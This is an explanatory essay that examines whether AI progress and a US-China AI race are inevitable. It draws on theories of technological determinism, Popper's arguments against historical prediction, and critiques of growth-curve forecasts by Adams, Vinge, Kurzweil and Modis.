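# Technological determinism and the claim that AI and great-power rivalry are inevitable

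## What does it mean to call a technology or a rivalry inevitable?

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) say that firms and governments will build far more capable systems whatever anyone decides, and that the United States and China will have to race each other to do it. Others reply that both outcomes depend on decisions not yet made. Philosophers, historians and sociologists have argued over the same question about earlier machines for more than a century, mostly under the name of technological determinism. The term covers a family of views which hold that technology develops by its own logic, determines the shape of society, or both.

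Full automation is probably the boldest thing that people call inevitable. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run the job-automation start-up Mechanize, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that machines will eventually do virtually all human jobs, and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". Other people say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, is inevitable because if one laboratory declines to build it, another will. Barnett and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. A third claim is that the United States and China must compete for AGI, or for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people), because whichever country holds back will lose. Barnett and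 colleagues name neither country, but they share the premise that a nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind.

People who call great-power rivalry inevitable usually rely on race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. A person can think that countries compete over AI and still reject this framing. Japan and Germany, for example, have competed in car-making for decades without either one winning.

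### What is supposed to happen, and when?

The claim "AGI is inevitable" can mean that AGI will exist eventually, or that it will exist by a given date, such as 2035. It can also mean that AGI will take a certain form, such as an agent that works alone rather than a tool that a person directs, or that it will have certain effects, such as most people losing their jobs. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

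The claim that AGI will exist at some time is hard to prove wrong, since there is always more time for it to come true. It is also of little use to a government, because it would still hold if AGI were delayed by forty years, a delay that would matter enormously to nearly everyone now alive. Barnett and colleagues accept that bans and regulation can delay a technology, so their claim is about the form AI will take, not the date. They insist that AI that replaces workers outright will win out over AI that assists them.

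The same goes for rivalry. The United States and China already compete over AI in the ordinary sense that their companies want the same customers and their armed forces watch each other. It doesn't follow that they must race to build superintelligence and drop every safety check, or that one of them must win. Two rivals can compete hard and still agree on some rules.

### Inevitable, likely, and out of one's hands

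In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2024) says that deterministic thinking takes the form "if x, then y", where doing x is bound to lead to y. She finds it among both enthusiasts and critics, since "social media will connect the world" and "social media will destroy democracy" both have this form. She recommends thinking in probabilities instead. This doesn't mean that anything could happen, because some futures are more likely than others. For example, a new bridge makes some futures of a city easier to reach and others harder. Chemotherapy does the same for a patient, but no responsible doctor promises a result.

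A forecaster who thinks AGI is very likely can say so, with a number if he has one, without calling it inevitable. "Inevitable" is a different kind of claim as well as a stronger one, because it implies that nobody can prevent the outcome. Whether people can prevent an event is a separate question from how likely it is. Nobody can prevent a large volcanic eruption, yet there may be none this decade. A man who has gone to work every weekday for twenty years will almost certainly go tomorrow, though he could choose to stay home.

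People also confuse "no single actor can stop it" with "nobody can stop it". Suppose, as an invented example, that ten laboratories could build AGI in the coming decade and that each independently has an 80% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.8^10, about 11%, so the chance that someone builds AGI is about 89%. If one laboratory shuts down for good, that chance falls only to 1 − 0.8^9, about 87%, so its staff can truthfully say that they had almost no power over the result.

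But suppose instead that an agreement raises each laboratory's chance of holding back to 99%. Then the chance that someone builds AGI is 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10%. So AGI isn't inevitable in this toy world, even though no single laboratory can stop it and it is likely unless the laboratories act together. (Real laboratories watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and this could push the figures either way.) Someone who thinks that no such agreement could ever hold may be right, but they need a political argument to show it, because the number of laboratories isn't enough.

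As a working definition, an outcome is inevitable to the degree that it would survive changes in people's choices and circumstances. The total solar eclipse of August 2, 2027 is near the inevitable end of this scale, because the Moon's shadow will cross southern Spain and Egypt regardless of any change in laws, companies, elections or wars before then. The landing of Americans on the Moon in July 1969 is near the other end. President Kennedy asked Congress for it in May 1961, and without his decision, probably no one would have paid for a landing by that date. Such outcomes are contingent, meaning that they would have been different had choices or chance events been different.

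Strictly, calling an outcome inevitable means that it will occur whatever the people concerned choose to do. Those people might be one engineer, one government or everybody, so the claim depends on whose choices it covers. It also depends on the starting date. In 1960, a Moon landing within the decade still required a decision, while by the early summer of 1969, with the rocket built and the crew trained, only an accident or a deliberate cancellation would have prevented it. An outcome can become harder to avoid because people keep making choices that favour it, and someone who calls AI inevitable today may be describing the result of such choices rather than claiming that choices don't matter.

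### The two halves of technological determinism

Technological determinism combines a theory of technology with a theory of society. In *Introductory essay*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) assess the two separately and reach different conclusions about them. The first theory is that technical change comes from outside society, driven by science or by a logic of its own. The second is that technical change then decides how people live together.

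They think that the theory of society is partly true, and they test it on the historian Lynn White's famous argument that the stirrup produced feudalism. In White's account, a rider with stirrups could strike hard with lance or sword without falling off. Fighting this way required long training, armour and warhorses, all expensive, so society reorganised itself to support a class of mounted warriors. But the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Among the Franks, the effect depended on other conditions as well. A decline in trade had left land as the only reliable source of wealth, and rulers could seize land and give it to knights.

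This is the difference between hard and soft determinism. A hard determinist holds that the technology produces the social result by itself, while a soft determinist holds that it is a real cause that works along with others. MacKenzie and Wajcman reject the hard version as a theory of society but leave room for the soft one. Soft determinism gives little support to a claim of inevitability, because if trade and landholding helped determine the stirrup's effects, different trade and landholding could have led to different effects.

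They disagree more strongly with the theory of technology. They worry that people who believe it will only ask how to adapt to technical change and never how to shape it.

A person can accept one half of determinism without the other. The American senator Bernie Sanders opened a video lecture in October 2025 with a view of AI that the historian G. Pascal Zachary calls "wholly deterministic" in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). Sanders does speak of AI as a force that acts on Americans from outside. But Zachary also reports that Sanders thinks the country can avert the worst of the job losses with a 32-hour week at full pay and higher taxes on the rich. Sanders takes the technology's arrival as given and its effects as open, which is at most half of determinism. This position seems to be common among politicians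 who call for "guardrails".

### From Marx to Winner

The historian Smith (1994), in the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill brings a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. Scholars still disagree about how literally to take him. On a hard reading, an economy's productive forces (roughly its tools, labour and know-how) directly cause its laws and politics, while on a softer one they do so only "in the last instance", with many other influences in between. Stillman, in *Marx Myths and Legends*, notes that readers have found support for both readings in Marx's 1859 preface, and regards the idea that Marx was an economic determinist as a myth.

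The term "technological determinism" apparently comes from the American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929), according to Chandler in *Technological or Media Determinism*. Veblen thought that daily work with machines changes how people reason and drives out the old habit of explaining events by somebody's intentions.

The French philosopher Jacques Ellul went further in *The Technological Society* (1954, English translation 1964). He wrote about "technique", by which he meant machines and every other method developed for efficiency, in government offices as much as in factories. Technique, he wrote, "has become autonomous". Andrew Feenberg, who quotes the line in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, points out that Ellul was describing all modern societies, whatever their politics. If Ellul was right, capitalist and communist countries would become much alike.

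The American political theorist Langdon Winner took Ellul seriously but looked more closely at particular technologies. He argued that designers can build a political choice into an object. His example was the roads of the New York builder Robert Moses, which in Winner's account made travel easy for some kinds of people and hard for others. He also argued that some technologies are more compatible with some forms of society than with others. A country that runs on plutonium, for example, may need heavy surveillance to prevent theft. MacKenzie and Wajcman observe that this forecast had not come true by the time they wrote, since the modest recycling of spent fuel had not reduced civil liberties, but they think arguments of this form deserve attention.

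By 2001 Winner had noticed that his colleagues had given up determinism and now wrote about branching points and negotiation between social groups, while nearly everyone else still believed that people "must scramble to catch up" with technical change. Zachary, who quotes the passage in *Technology and Society*, thinks that nothing fundamental has changed in the twenty-five years since. Soldiers and statesmen seem to share the belief, since Walton (2019) remarks in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that they often see technology as transformative.

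### Bimber's three readings

The argument over technological determinism may persist partly because people use the term for several doctrines. The political scientist Bruce Bimber made this case in Smith's collection, and *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the book on the technology blog The Frailest Thing, outlines it.

Bimber distinguishes a norm-based reading, a law-like ("nomological") reading and an unintended-consequences reading. On the norm-based reading, technology governs a society whose members have come to judge everything by efficiency and output and have stopped arguing about other goals. Ellul's concept of technique fits this reading well. On the law-like reading, laws connect technological causes to social effects, so that a given set of machines can lead to only one kind of society. This reading closely resembles historicism, the belief that history follows laws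 or patterns from which its future course can be predicted, which the philosopher Karl Popper attacked. On the unintended-consequences reading, people lose control of technology because nobody foresees its effects.

Bimber counts only the law-like reading as determinism. If a society follows a norm of efficiency, the outcome depends on its members' values, which they can change. Unforeseen effects aren't necessarily inevitable either, since they may have depended on choices at every step. After working through the case of Marx, Bimber concludes that a theory of history strong enough to pass his test would not be plausible. He advises against using the word "determinism" in debates about the social effects of technology.

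That may be too tidy, since the weaker readings describe something real, but his distinctions are useful for AI. Barnett and colleagues write of "unavoidable economic incentives", which sounds like a law, but incentives only move people who want what is on offer. The claim is therefore closer to the norm-based reading, in which AI will come as long as boards and ministries rank speed and profit above caution. A determinist can answer that they have no real choice about the ranking, because competition eliminates the firms and states that rank things differently. The argument then depends mainly on competition, and on whether the competitors could ever agree to limit it.

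### Determinism and fatalism

A determinist, in the general philosophical sense, believes that earlier events cause everything that happens, including human choices. A fatalist believes that certain things will happen whatever anyone chooses. People easily slip from one belief to the other. Suppose pollsters correctly predict a landslide. The result was predictable, and it may have had causes going back years, but it happened because people voted for the winner, and she would have lost if no one had.

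The ancient Stoics, who were determinists, already had to deal with this confusion. In *On Fate*, Cicero records their opponents' argument that if fate has settled whether a sick man will recover, he may as well not call the doctor. The Stoic Chrysippus answered that fate may have settled both that the man calls the doctor and that he recovers because of it. He added that it makes no sense to say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent.

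An inevitability claim about AI can therefore fail even if determinism is true. *human agency at stake*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, makes the related claim that automation is inevitable but that its inevitability is not what curtails human agency. Whether AI will be built "regardless of what we choose" depends largely on who "we" are. The claim may well be true if "we" means any one of us, as it was of the ten laboratories. It fails if "we" means all of us together, because nobody would be left to build AI if we all chose not to.

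Rivalry is a clearer case than technology because it consists of what the rivals do. The claim that the United States and China will race for AGI whatever they choose contradicts itself, since they can only race by choosing to. A more careful claim is that each government will probably choose to race, given what it expects the other to do. This is a forecast about choices, and evidence about how governments make them could count for or against it.

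## What is Popper's argument against historical inevitability, and does it hold?

Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, wrote two books against the belief that history has a course which people can discover but cannot change. They were *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which grew out of a paper he read in 1936 and a series of articles in the journal *Economica* in 1944 and 1945. Popper argued mostly against Marx and said little about machines, but his argument, if it works, applies to any claim that some future event will happen whatever people choose.

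### What Popper was attacking, and why

Popper used "historicists" for people who believed that history has laws and that the main job of social scientists is to predict its course from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, historicists also thought that once experts had made the main predictions, politicians could only ease the arrival of what was coming anyway, or in Marx's phrase, lessen its "birth pangs". Barnett and colleagues similarly leave people little to do about full automation except ease its arrival.

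According to McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, Popper counted Plato, Hegel, Comte, Mill, Marx, Spengler and Toynbee among the historicists. Some of them expected progress, while Plato and Spengler expected decline.

Popper had personal reasons for writing. As a teenager he was briefly drawn to Marxism, and in the 1920s and 1930s he watched Austria's democratic parties fail to stop fascism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the Marxists in effect welcomed fascism, because they believed it was a necessary step towards the collapse of capitalism. Popper left for New Zealand in 1937, a year before Germany annexed Austria. He later dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (2010) describes a political aim as well.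 Popper wanted to deny historicists the excuse that knowing the law of history entitled them to remove whatever stood in its way.

Some readers doubted that anyone held the theory Popper attacked. In *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse wrote that he often couldn't tell who had ever held it. He also objected to the word "historicism", because philosophers already used it for nearly the opposite idea, that every culture is unique. Marcuse had a point about the missing opponents, and it also applies to AI. Plenty of people who say "inevitable" only mean "very likely", and Popper's argument is not aimed at them.

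### The argument of 1957

In the preface to the 1957 book, Popper conceded that his earlier arguments had only shown historicism to be a poor method. He now claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The blog post Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
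2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of historical development that would support predictions in the way that physics does.
5. So historicists have an aim that they cannot achieve, and historicism collapses.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected the growing population to run out of food. Malthus used the best knowledge of his day, but he couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing more food and having fewer children.

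Popper's argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. His short defence of this claim is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1900 had predicted the general theory of relativity in full, including its equations, physicists would have had the theory then, and Einstein would have had nothing to discover in 1915.

Popper admitted that this was not yet a proof, but said he had worked one out elsewhere, and he published it at length in *The Open Universe* (1982). He concludes that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The argument is mainly about timing. Suppose a computer will finish a long calculation at six o'clock, and someone asks it at noon for the answer. If it can work out the answer by noon, the result no longer lies in the future; otherwise,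 the answer comes too late to be a prediction. A faster program only makes the result arrive sooner. To predict itself, the computer must also describe itself, and each step of the description changes the computer.

Popper applied the same reasoning to groups of predictors who share their results, and so to a whole society. He concluded that a society can't predict its own future discoveries.

McDonough traces the claim about knowledge to Popper's indeterminism, his view that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, but the proof doesn't depend on that view. Even a computer, which is about as clock-like as anything can be, can't produce a result before it has finished computing it. The laws of physics may already fix every future discovery, as a determinist thinks, but the determinist still wouldn't learn what those discoveries were in time to predict them.

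Popper wrote in the preface that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence it. He said economists and others can still test their theories by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

A forecast of AGI seems highly vulnerable to this argument because nobody has yet shown that they know how to build AGI, but how vulnerable it is depends on what is left to discover. A forecaster who believes that today's methods will get there with more computing power isn't predicting an unknown discovery, so Popper's argument hardly applies, though the forecast may be wrong for other reasons. The argument does apply if the forecaster thinks AGI needs a new idea and still gives a firm date, because that means predicting when the idea will be discovered, which Popper said nobody can do.

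### Does it hold?

Philosophers have criticized the argument harshly. In his 1978 article "Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?", Peter Urbach concluded that none of them is.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, from an institute with no sympathy for Marx, argues that Popper commits a simple fallacy. According to the article, he defines future knowledge as what people will know later but don't know now. By that definition we have none of it now, but the definition can't show that there will be any such knowledge. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the right answer to a question he doesn't know the right answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam will include any such questions, so the whole class may still get full marks.

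The objection is correct, so Popper cannot refute historical prediction for "strictly logical reasons" alone. He also needs the premise that people will go on making discoveries and that these will go on changing history. Mises Wire accepts this as likely, as nearly everyone would, but it is itself a small historical prediction based on the past record.

People can also foresee that somebody will solve a problem without knowing the solution. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who expected television but had no idea how to make a set. The Human Genome Project is a better case because it had a timetable. It began in 1990 with a plan to read the human genome in fifteen years, and in 2003 its scientists announced that they had finished. Nobody knew the sequence in 1990, but the planners knew how to go about finding it.

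Such forecasts can also fail badly. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades, and seventy years later there was still no fusion power station. The genome planners had a method that already worked on a small scale, while Bhabha was counting on one that nobody had, and that difference seems to matter. AGI forecasters disagree about which of these two cases theirs resembles.

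Popper's proof is about predicting one's own future results, so an outsider can get around it. In 1945 American physicists could predict that Soviet physicists would learn to build an atomic bomb, because they had just built one themselves. The Soviets succeeded by August 1949. But this only works for predicting people who are behind, and as far as we know, nobody is ahead of humanity as a whole.

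A forecaster can also give odds. Roughly one in ten drugs that companies start testing on people eventually wins approval. No one can predict which ones will work, but an investor with a stake in a hundred of them can make a decent guess at how many will. So the growth of knowledge can be quite predictable overall, even when individual discoveries are not. But the investor can draw on thousands of past trials. Nobody has built AGI, so the odds people give for it are based on much weaker evidence.

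The biggest gap in the argument is the step from unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history. If discoveries influence history, we can't predict all of it, but we may still be able to predict some of it. In 1958 United Nations demographers projected a world population of roughly 6.3 billion for 2000, and the real figure was about 6.1 billion, even though they couldn't have foreseen the effects of the contraceptive pill or the new high-yield wheats. They were somewhat lucky, because some of their errors cancelled out. Mises Wire makes the same point about Marx. Even if Popper is right that we can't know every important development, the fall of capitalism could be one of those we can.

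Popper's defenders can answer that some later discovery might upset any forecast, as happened to Malthus's. McDonough takes this to be the core of the argument and thinks it refutes Marx. Marx claimed to have found a law of society comparable to Newton's laws of motion, with feudalism, capitalism and socialism following in a fixed order. To derive a prediction from such a law, he would have to state all the relevant conditions, but nobody can state what people will know in fifty years. McDonough thinks the argument fails against Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*, because Spengler relied on a feeling for destiny and Popper ruled out only rational or scientific methods. This is a weak defence of inevitability, because one person's feeling about where AI is heading gives nobody else a reason to agree.

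Popper seems right that nobody can derive a society's future from laws with the certainty that "inevitable" suggests, at least where the outcome depends on things people have yet to learn. But his argument doesn't show that such an outcome can't be highly probable, since many good forecasts could be upset by a discovery.

### Laws and trends

Popper's arguments from before 1957 have held up better than the new one, though he rated them lower. One of them relies on the difference between a law and a trend. A law holds whenever its conditions are met, while a trend is a pattern in past values that continues only as long as its causes do.

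Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes Popper's example of how a law helps explain an event. A thread that can carry one pound breaks when someone hangs two pounds on it. To explain the break, we have to deduce it from both a law and particular facts. The law is that threads of this kind break under anything heavier than a pound, and the facts are that this is such a thread and that the weight was two pounds.

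A trend describes only what has happened at some place and time. Marx had noticed a trend towards the accumulation of "means of production", such as factories and machines. Popper remarked that we should hardly expect it to continue in a population that was shrinking fast. He said the central mistake of historicism was to treat trends as though they needed no conditions, and he blamed this on the historicist's inability to imagine the circumstances in which his favourite trend would stop. The rise in AI test scores is a trend in this sense, and it depends on at least money, chips and electricity.

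Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, adds that even someone who knows several of the conditions a trend depends on can never be sure of having found them all, and so can't say how long the trend will last. That is true, but trends can still guide decisions. A town can sensibly plan a new school because its population has grown for ten years, and Popper never denied that trends are useful in practice.

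Popper examined one trend that bears directly on technology. Comte and Mill believed that science and industry advance because the human mind tends towards progress. Popper replied that the mind also tends towards forgetfulness, laziness and dogmatism, and he imagined how someone could stop progress. Critical Rationalism's *situational logic in the poverty of historicism* (2010), a blog post on the book's last sections, lists his answers. A government could close or take control of laboratories, scientific journals, conferences, universities and printing presses. He used these examples to show that scientific progress depends on institutions that somebody has to fund and protect by law.

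Popper went on to say that progress ultimately depends on political freedom and democracy, a claim that is much more doubtful. The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in October 1957, the year his book came out.

Popper also argued that human history has happened only once, so nobody can test a supposed law of it on a second case. Watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, won't help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. This is a good objection to theories about the whole of history, but a weaker one to theories about parts of it. Dozens of countries have industrialised, and inventors have often made the same invention independently, so historians of technology have more than one case to study.

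### Eclipses and revolutions

Popper's argument starts from the difference between a conditional prediction, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow", and an unconditional prophecy, of the form "Y will happen". Historicists often reasoned that if astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead, perhaps social scientists could one day predict a revolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper replied that scientists mostly make conditional predictions, and that even the prophecy of an eclipse comes from them. Astronomers use the laws of motion to work out where the Moon will be if it is now in a certain place, and then check that it is there.

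Astronomers can predict eclipses, such as the one in August 2027, so far ahead only because the solar system is isolated, its arrangement hardly changes, and its motions repeat. Few systems in nature are like that, and Popper thought modern society was surely not one of them. Success in predicting eclipses is therefore no reason to think that anyone can predict politics years ahead.

An unconditional forecast about AI should therefore come with the conditions it depends on. "China will have superintelligence by 2035" might become "if Chinese firms can get enough chips, if present methods keep improving, and if neither their own government nor a treaty stops them, China will have superintelligence by 2035". The second version is more useful because people can argue about each "if" separately, and it no longer makes the outcome sound inevitable.

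### The Oedipus effect

Unlike the Moon, people can hear a forecast about themselves and react to it. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek story, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father and marry his mother. He leaves home to escape this, then kills a stranger in a fight and marries the man's widow, not knowing that they are his real parents. Philosophy by the Way (2019), a blog, quotes Popper's autobiography, where he says he chose the name because the oracle had a leading part in the events that fulfilled its prophecy.

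The sociologist Robert Merton coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to make it true, but a forecast can also defeat itself. McDonough thinks this happened to Marx's forecast, because capitalists could read his books, learn what was supposed to destroy them, and change their ways in time. Germany fits this account fairly well, since Bismarck introduced sickness insurance for workers in 1883 partly to draw them away from the socialists. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Marx's forecast and how much to the socialists' votes.

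Public forecasting is still possible. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster can often allow for the effect of his own forecast. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote without a published forecast, and that she loses a fifth of a point for every point by which a published forecast puts her above 50%. If the pollster publishes 60%, she gets 58% and he is wrong. If he publishes 58.3%, she loses about 1.7 points, gets 58.3%, and he is right. Simon proved that there is always a forecast that matches the result it produces, as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the result.

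A yes-or-no decision can break that condition. If a minister always does the opposite of what experts predict, no published forecast of her decision can come true. Real ministers rarely behave this way, but a warning that a race is coming may well lead one government to arm and another to negotiate.

Popper once thought that the Oedipus effect separated the social sciences from the natural sciences, but he later decided that something similar happens in biology. *Popper and the Oedipus effect*, a Brazilian philosophy paper, argues that he never resolved the inconsistencies the effect caused in his work. That may be so, but the effect is a problem for inevitability claims regardless of his wider philosophy of science. If an outcome will happen only because people believe the forecast, it depends on their choices and so isn't inevitable.

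### Situational logic and piecemeal reform

Popper thought history could be explained, and he wanted historians to do it by "situational logic", which means working out what people wanted, what they believed and what options they had, and then asking what it made sense for them to do. For example, two petrol stations at the same crossroads might each keep cutting prices because the other would otherwise take its customers. We can explain this price war without any law of history, and we can also see what would end it, such as one owner buying both stations.

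The same kind of explanation works for a laboratory that hurries because it expects a rival to release a product first. It shows why hurrying makes sense to the people there and which facts would have to change before they slowed down. People sometimes panic or misread their situation, so this method can predict only what they are likely to do.

Popper contrasted such explanations with what he called historical interpretations. The passages in Critical Rationalism show that he had no objection to a historian who tells history as the story of class struggle, of scientific and industrial progress, or of the open society against the closed one (his own favourite). These are points of view, and some are more fruitful than others. The mistake is to treat one of them as a tested theory because many facts fit it. Those facts are not evidence for it if every possible fact would fit. Race framing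 can go wrong in the same way. Someone who sees every Chinese chip factory as a move in the race, and every Chinese offer of talks as a trick to win it, has an interpretation that no evidence could correct.

In politics, Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers take on one recognised evil at a time, watch for unintended effects, and correct their mistakes as they go. When planners try to remake a whole society, so much changes at once that nobody can tell what caused what, and the planners are tempted to silence critics who could point out their mistakes. According to the encyclopedia, Popper thought such planning "inevitably disastrous". That phrase seems to conflict with his case against inevitability, but he could defend it as a conditional prediction, since it applies only if people attempt such planning.

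The advice doesn't strictly follow from the argument about knowledge, because a small reform can have enormous effects that nobody foresaw. It works best where people can undo what they have done, so it gives little support for releasing a technology that nobody could recall and relying on later corrections.

### Questions for an inevitability claim

Popper's tools are useful even to people who reject his refutation. They suggest five questions to ask anyone who says a technology or rivalry is inevitable.

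1. Is it a law or a trend? Someone who says that AI will keep improving as it has should be able to name the law that makes it do so, or else admit that he is describing the last few years.
2. On what conditions does it depend? A good way to find them is Popper's exercise with the printing presses, which is to try to imagine how someone could bring the trend to a stop.
3. Who would have to act for it to fail? Situational logic can then help to show whether those people have, or could be given, a reason to act.
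4. Does the claim itself alter the outcome? A forecast of a race may help to start one, or may frighten the rivals into talks.
5. What would count against it? Marx expected the revolution to come first in the most advanced capitalist countries, and it came in Russia. McDonough reports that some Marxists put this down to the genius of Lenin, although on their own theory gifted individuals were not supposed to matter. Little could count against the forecast of Barnett and colleagues either, since it has no date.

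A claim can do badly on all five questions and its outcome may still be likely. Suppose a man in 1900 was certain that people would soon fly because a Law of Progress required it. There was no such law, and Popper would easily have refuted his argument, but the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. A better forecaster would instead have looked at gliders, petrol engines and the people who were trying to combine them.

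## Do trends in AI progress show where AI must go?

Many people who think advanced AI is inevitable point to a curve of some measure, such as computing power, test scores or the length of tasks a machine can finish. Popper would have called such a curve a trend and asked what keeps it going. The people who extend these curves furthest have usually claimed to have found a law, a practice that began before computers existed.

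### From coal to the Singularity

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, the American historian Henry Adams measured progress by coal output. The world's output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and he found a similar rate in the power of steamships. In 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean on a ship with 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He had no such figures for the eighteenth century, so he suggested a doubling time of fifty or twenty-five years and said the choice hardly mattered. He still called the law "definite and constant as any law of mechanics" and thought it useless to resist.

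Five years later, in an essay in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams added dates. He supposed that human thought moves through phases, each lasting the square root of the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so an electric phase would last about seventeen and end in 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would then bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921, or in about 2025 if the mechanical phase lasted a century longer. But the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60. If he had counted in months, the electric phase would have lasted only five years and ended in 1905.

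Adams was partly playing, and he invited physicists to try another formula if his didn't fit. Burich (1987) quotes him admitting that he would try "as many methods as science knew" to find a sequence in history. Anyone who tries enough formulas on a handful of dates will find one that fits. If coal output had doubled ten more times after 1900, the world would have mined roughly 800 billion tonnes in 2000, but it mined under 5 billion.

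The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the argument about computers. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His "Singularity" is the point at which such an intelligence drives progress and our old ways of predicting stop working. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about AI's future, find three mechanisms in his paper:

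- Technology, and computer hardware above all, keeps improving at an accelerating pace.
- Machines that can design better machines set off an "intelligence explosion", an idea Vinge took from the British statistician I. J. Good.
- People compete, so a law against building such machines only ensures that someone else gets them first.

Of Vinge's arguments, only the one about competition supports his claim that the Singularity is inevitable. He uses the hardware trend to predict when superhuman machines will arrive, and the intelligence explosion to describe what happens after they exist. His claim that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will" is about how people behave, which no graph of computer speeds can settle. But he was more careful than some of his followers, because he described what we should see if he was wrong. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s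 because designers could no longer cope with its complexity.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed much more in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. It had doubled every three years up to 1950, then every two years, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. He accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then fast, then levelling off. But he argued that growth as a whole stays exponential because a new technology always takes over, as relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits had each done in turn. He applied his law to all evolution since the first cells, and Fisher and Severini report that he later extended it back to the Big Bang. He has also called the Singularity our "destiny". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his dates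 as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a person can, and 2045 for the Singularity.

Kurzweil supports the law with a small model. He assumes that computing power is proportional to W, our knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to computing power. This gives dW/dt = kW, whose solution is the exponential W = W₀e^(kt). But the result depends on the assumption that each unit of knowledge always produces new knowledge at the same rate. If discoveries get harder, so that W grows at a rate proportional to its square root, then W eventually grows only as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If the rate is instead proportional to W², W becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Over a short period, the three curves can look similar.

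Some of Kurzweil's dates have passed. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, in about 2023. Nvidia's best gaming card of late 2022 cost about $1,600 and, by the company's count, did about 1.3 × 10^15 simple (8-bit) operations per second, about 24 times fewer per dollar than he expected. Kurzweil could answer that this gap is fewer than five doublings, but the doublings had slowed. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) found that graphics chips took about two and a half years to double in speed per dollar between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, his date would be about eleven years too early.

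### S-curves and the charge of historicism

The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, has been Kurzweil's most persistent critic. Modis (2011) says in *There Will Be No Singularity* that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. Once growth reaches 13% of its ceiling, an exponential fitted to the early points runs about 15% too high (1/0.87 is 1.15), a gap that is hard to overlook. So if a curve has begun to look explosive but hasn't visibly bent, he puts it at between 10% and 13% of its ceiling. That would leave room for growth to roughly ten times the present level. His *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* reaches the same conclusion.

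He is surely right that real growth meets limits. But an exponential has no point at which it becomes explosive, and the apparent "knee" moves when the scale of the graph changes. Well below 10% of the ceiling, the gap between an exponential and an S-curve is too small to find in noisy data, so a forecaster can't locate the ceiling. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replied that the two men simply disagree about how long the S-curves will take to level off.

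Modis also made a forecast that went badly wrong. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) put internet use at 68% of the population in the United States and 8% in the world outside the US and Europe, and declared the boom years over. He had fitted an S-curve that levelled off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini note that he offered this figure as notional, and put American use at about 92% today. His forecast for poorer countries was worse. He thought significant growth there was a couple of decades away, but by 2015 about a third of people in developing countries were online, many of them by phone. The phone had taken over from the desktop computer, which fits Kurzweil's claim that new technologies take over from old ones.

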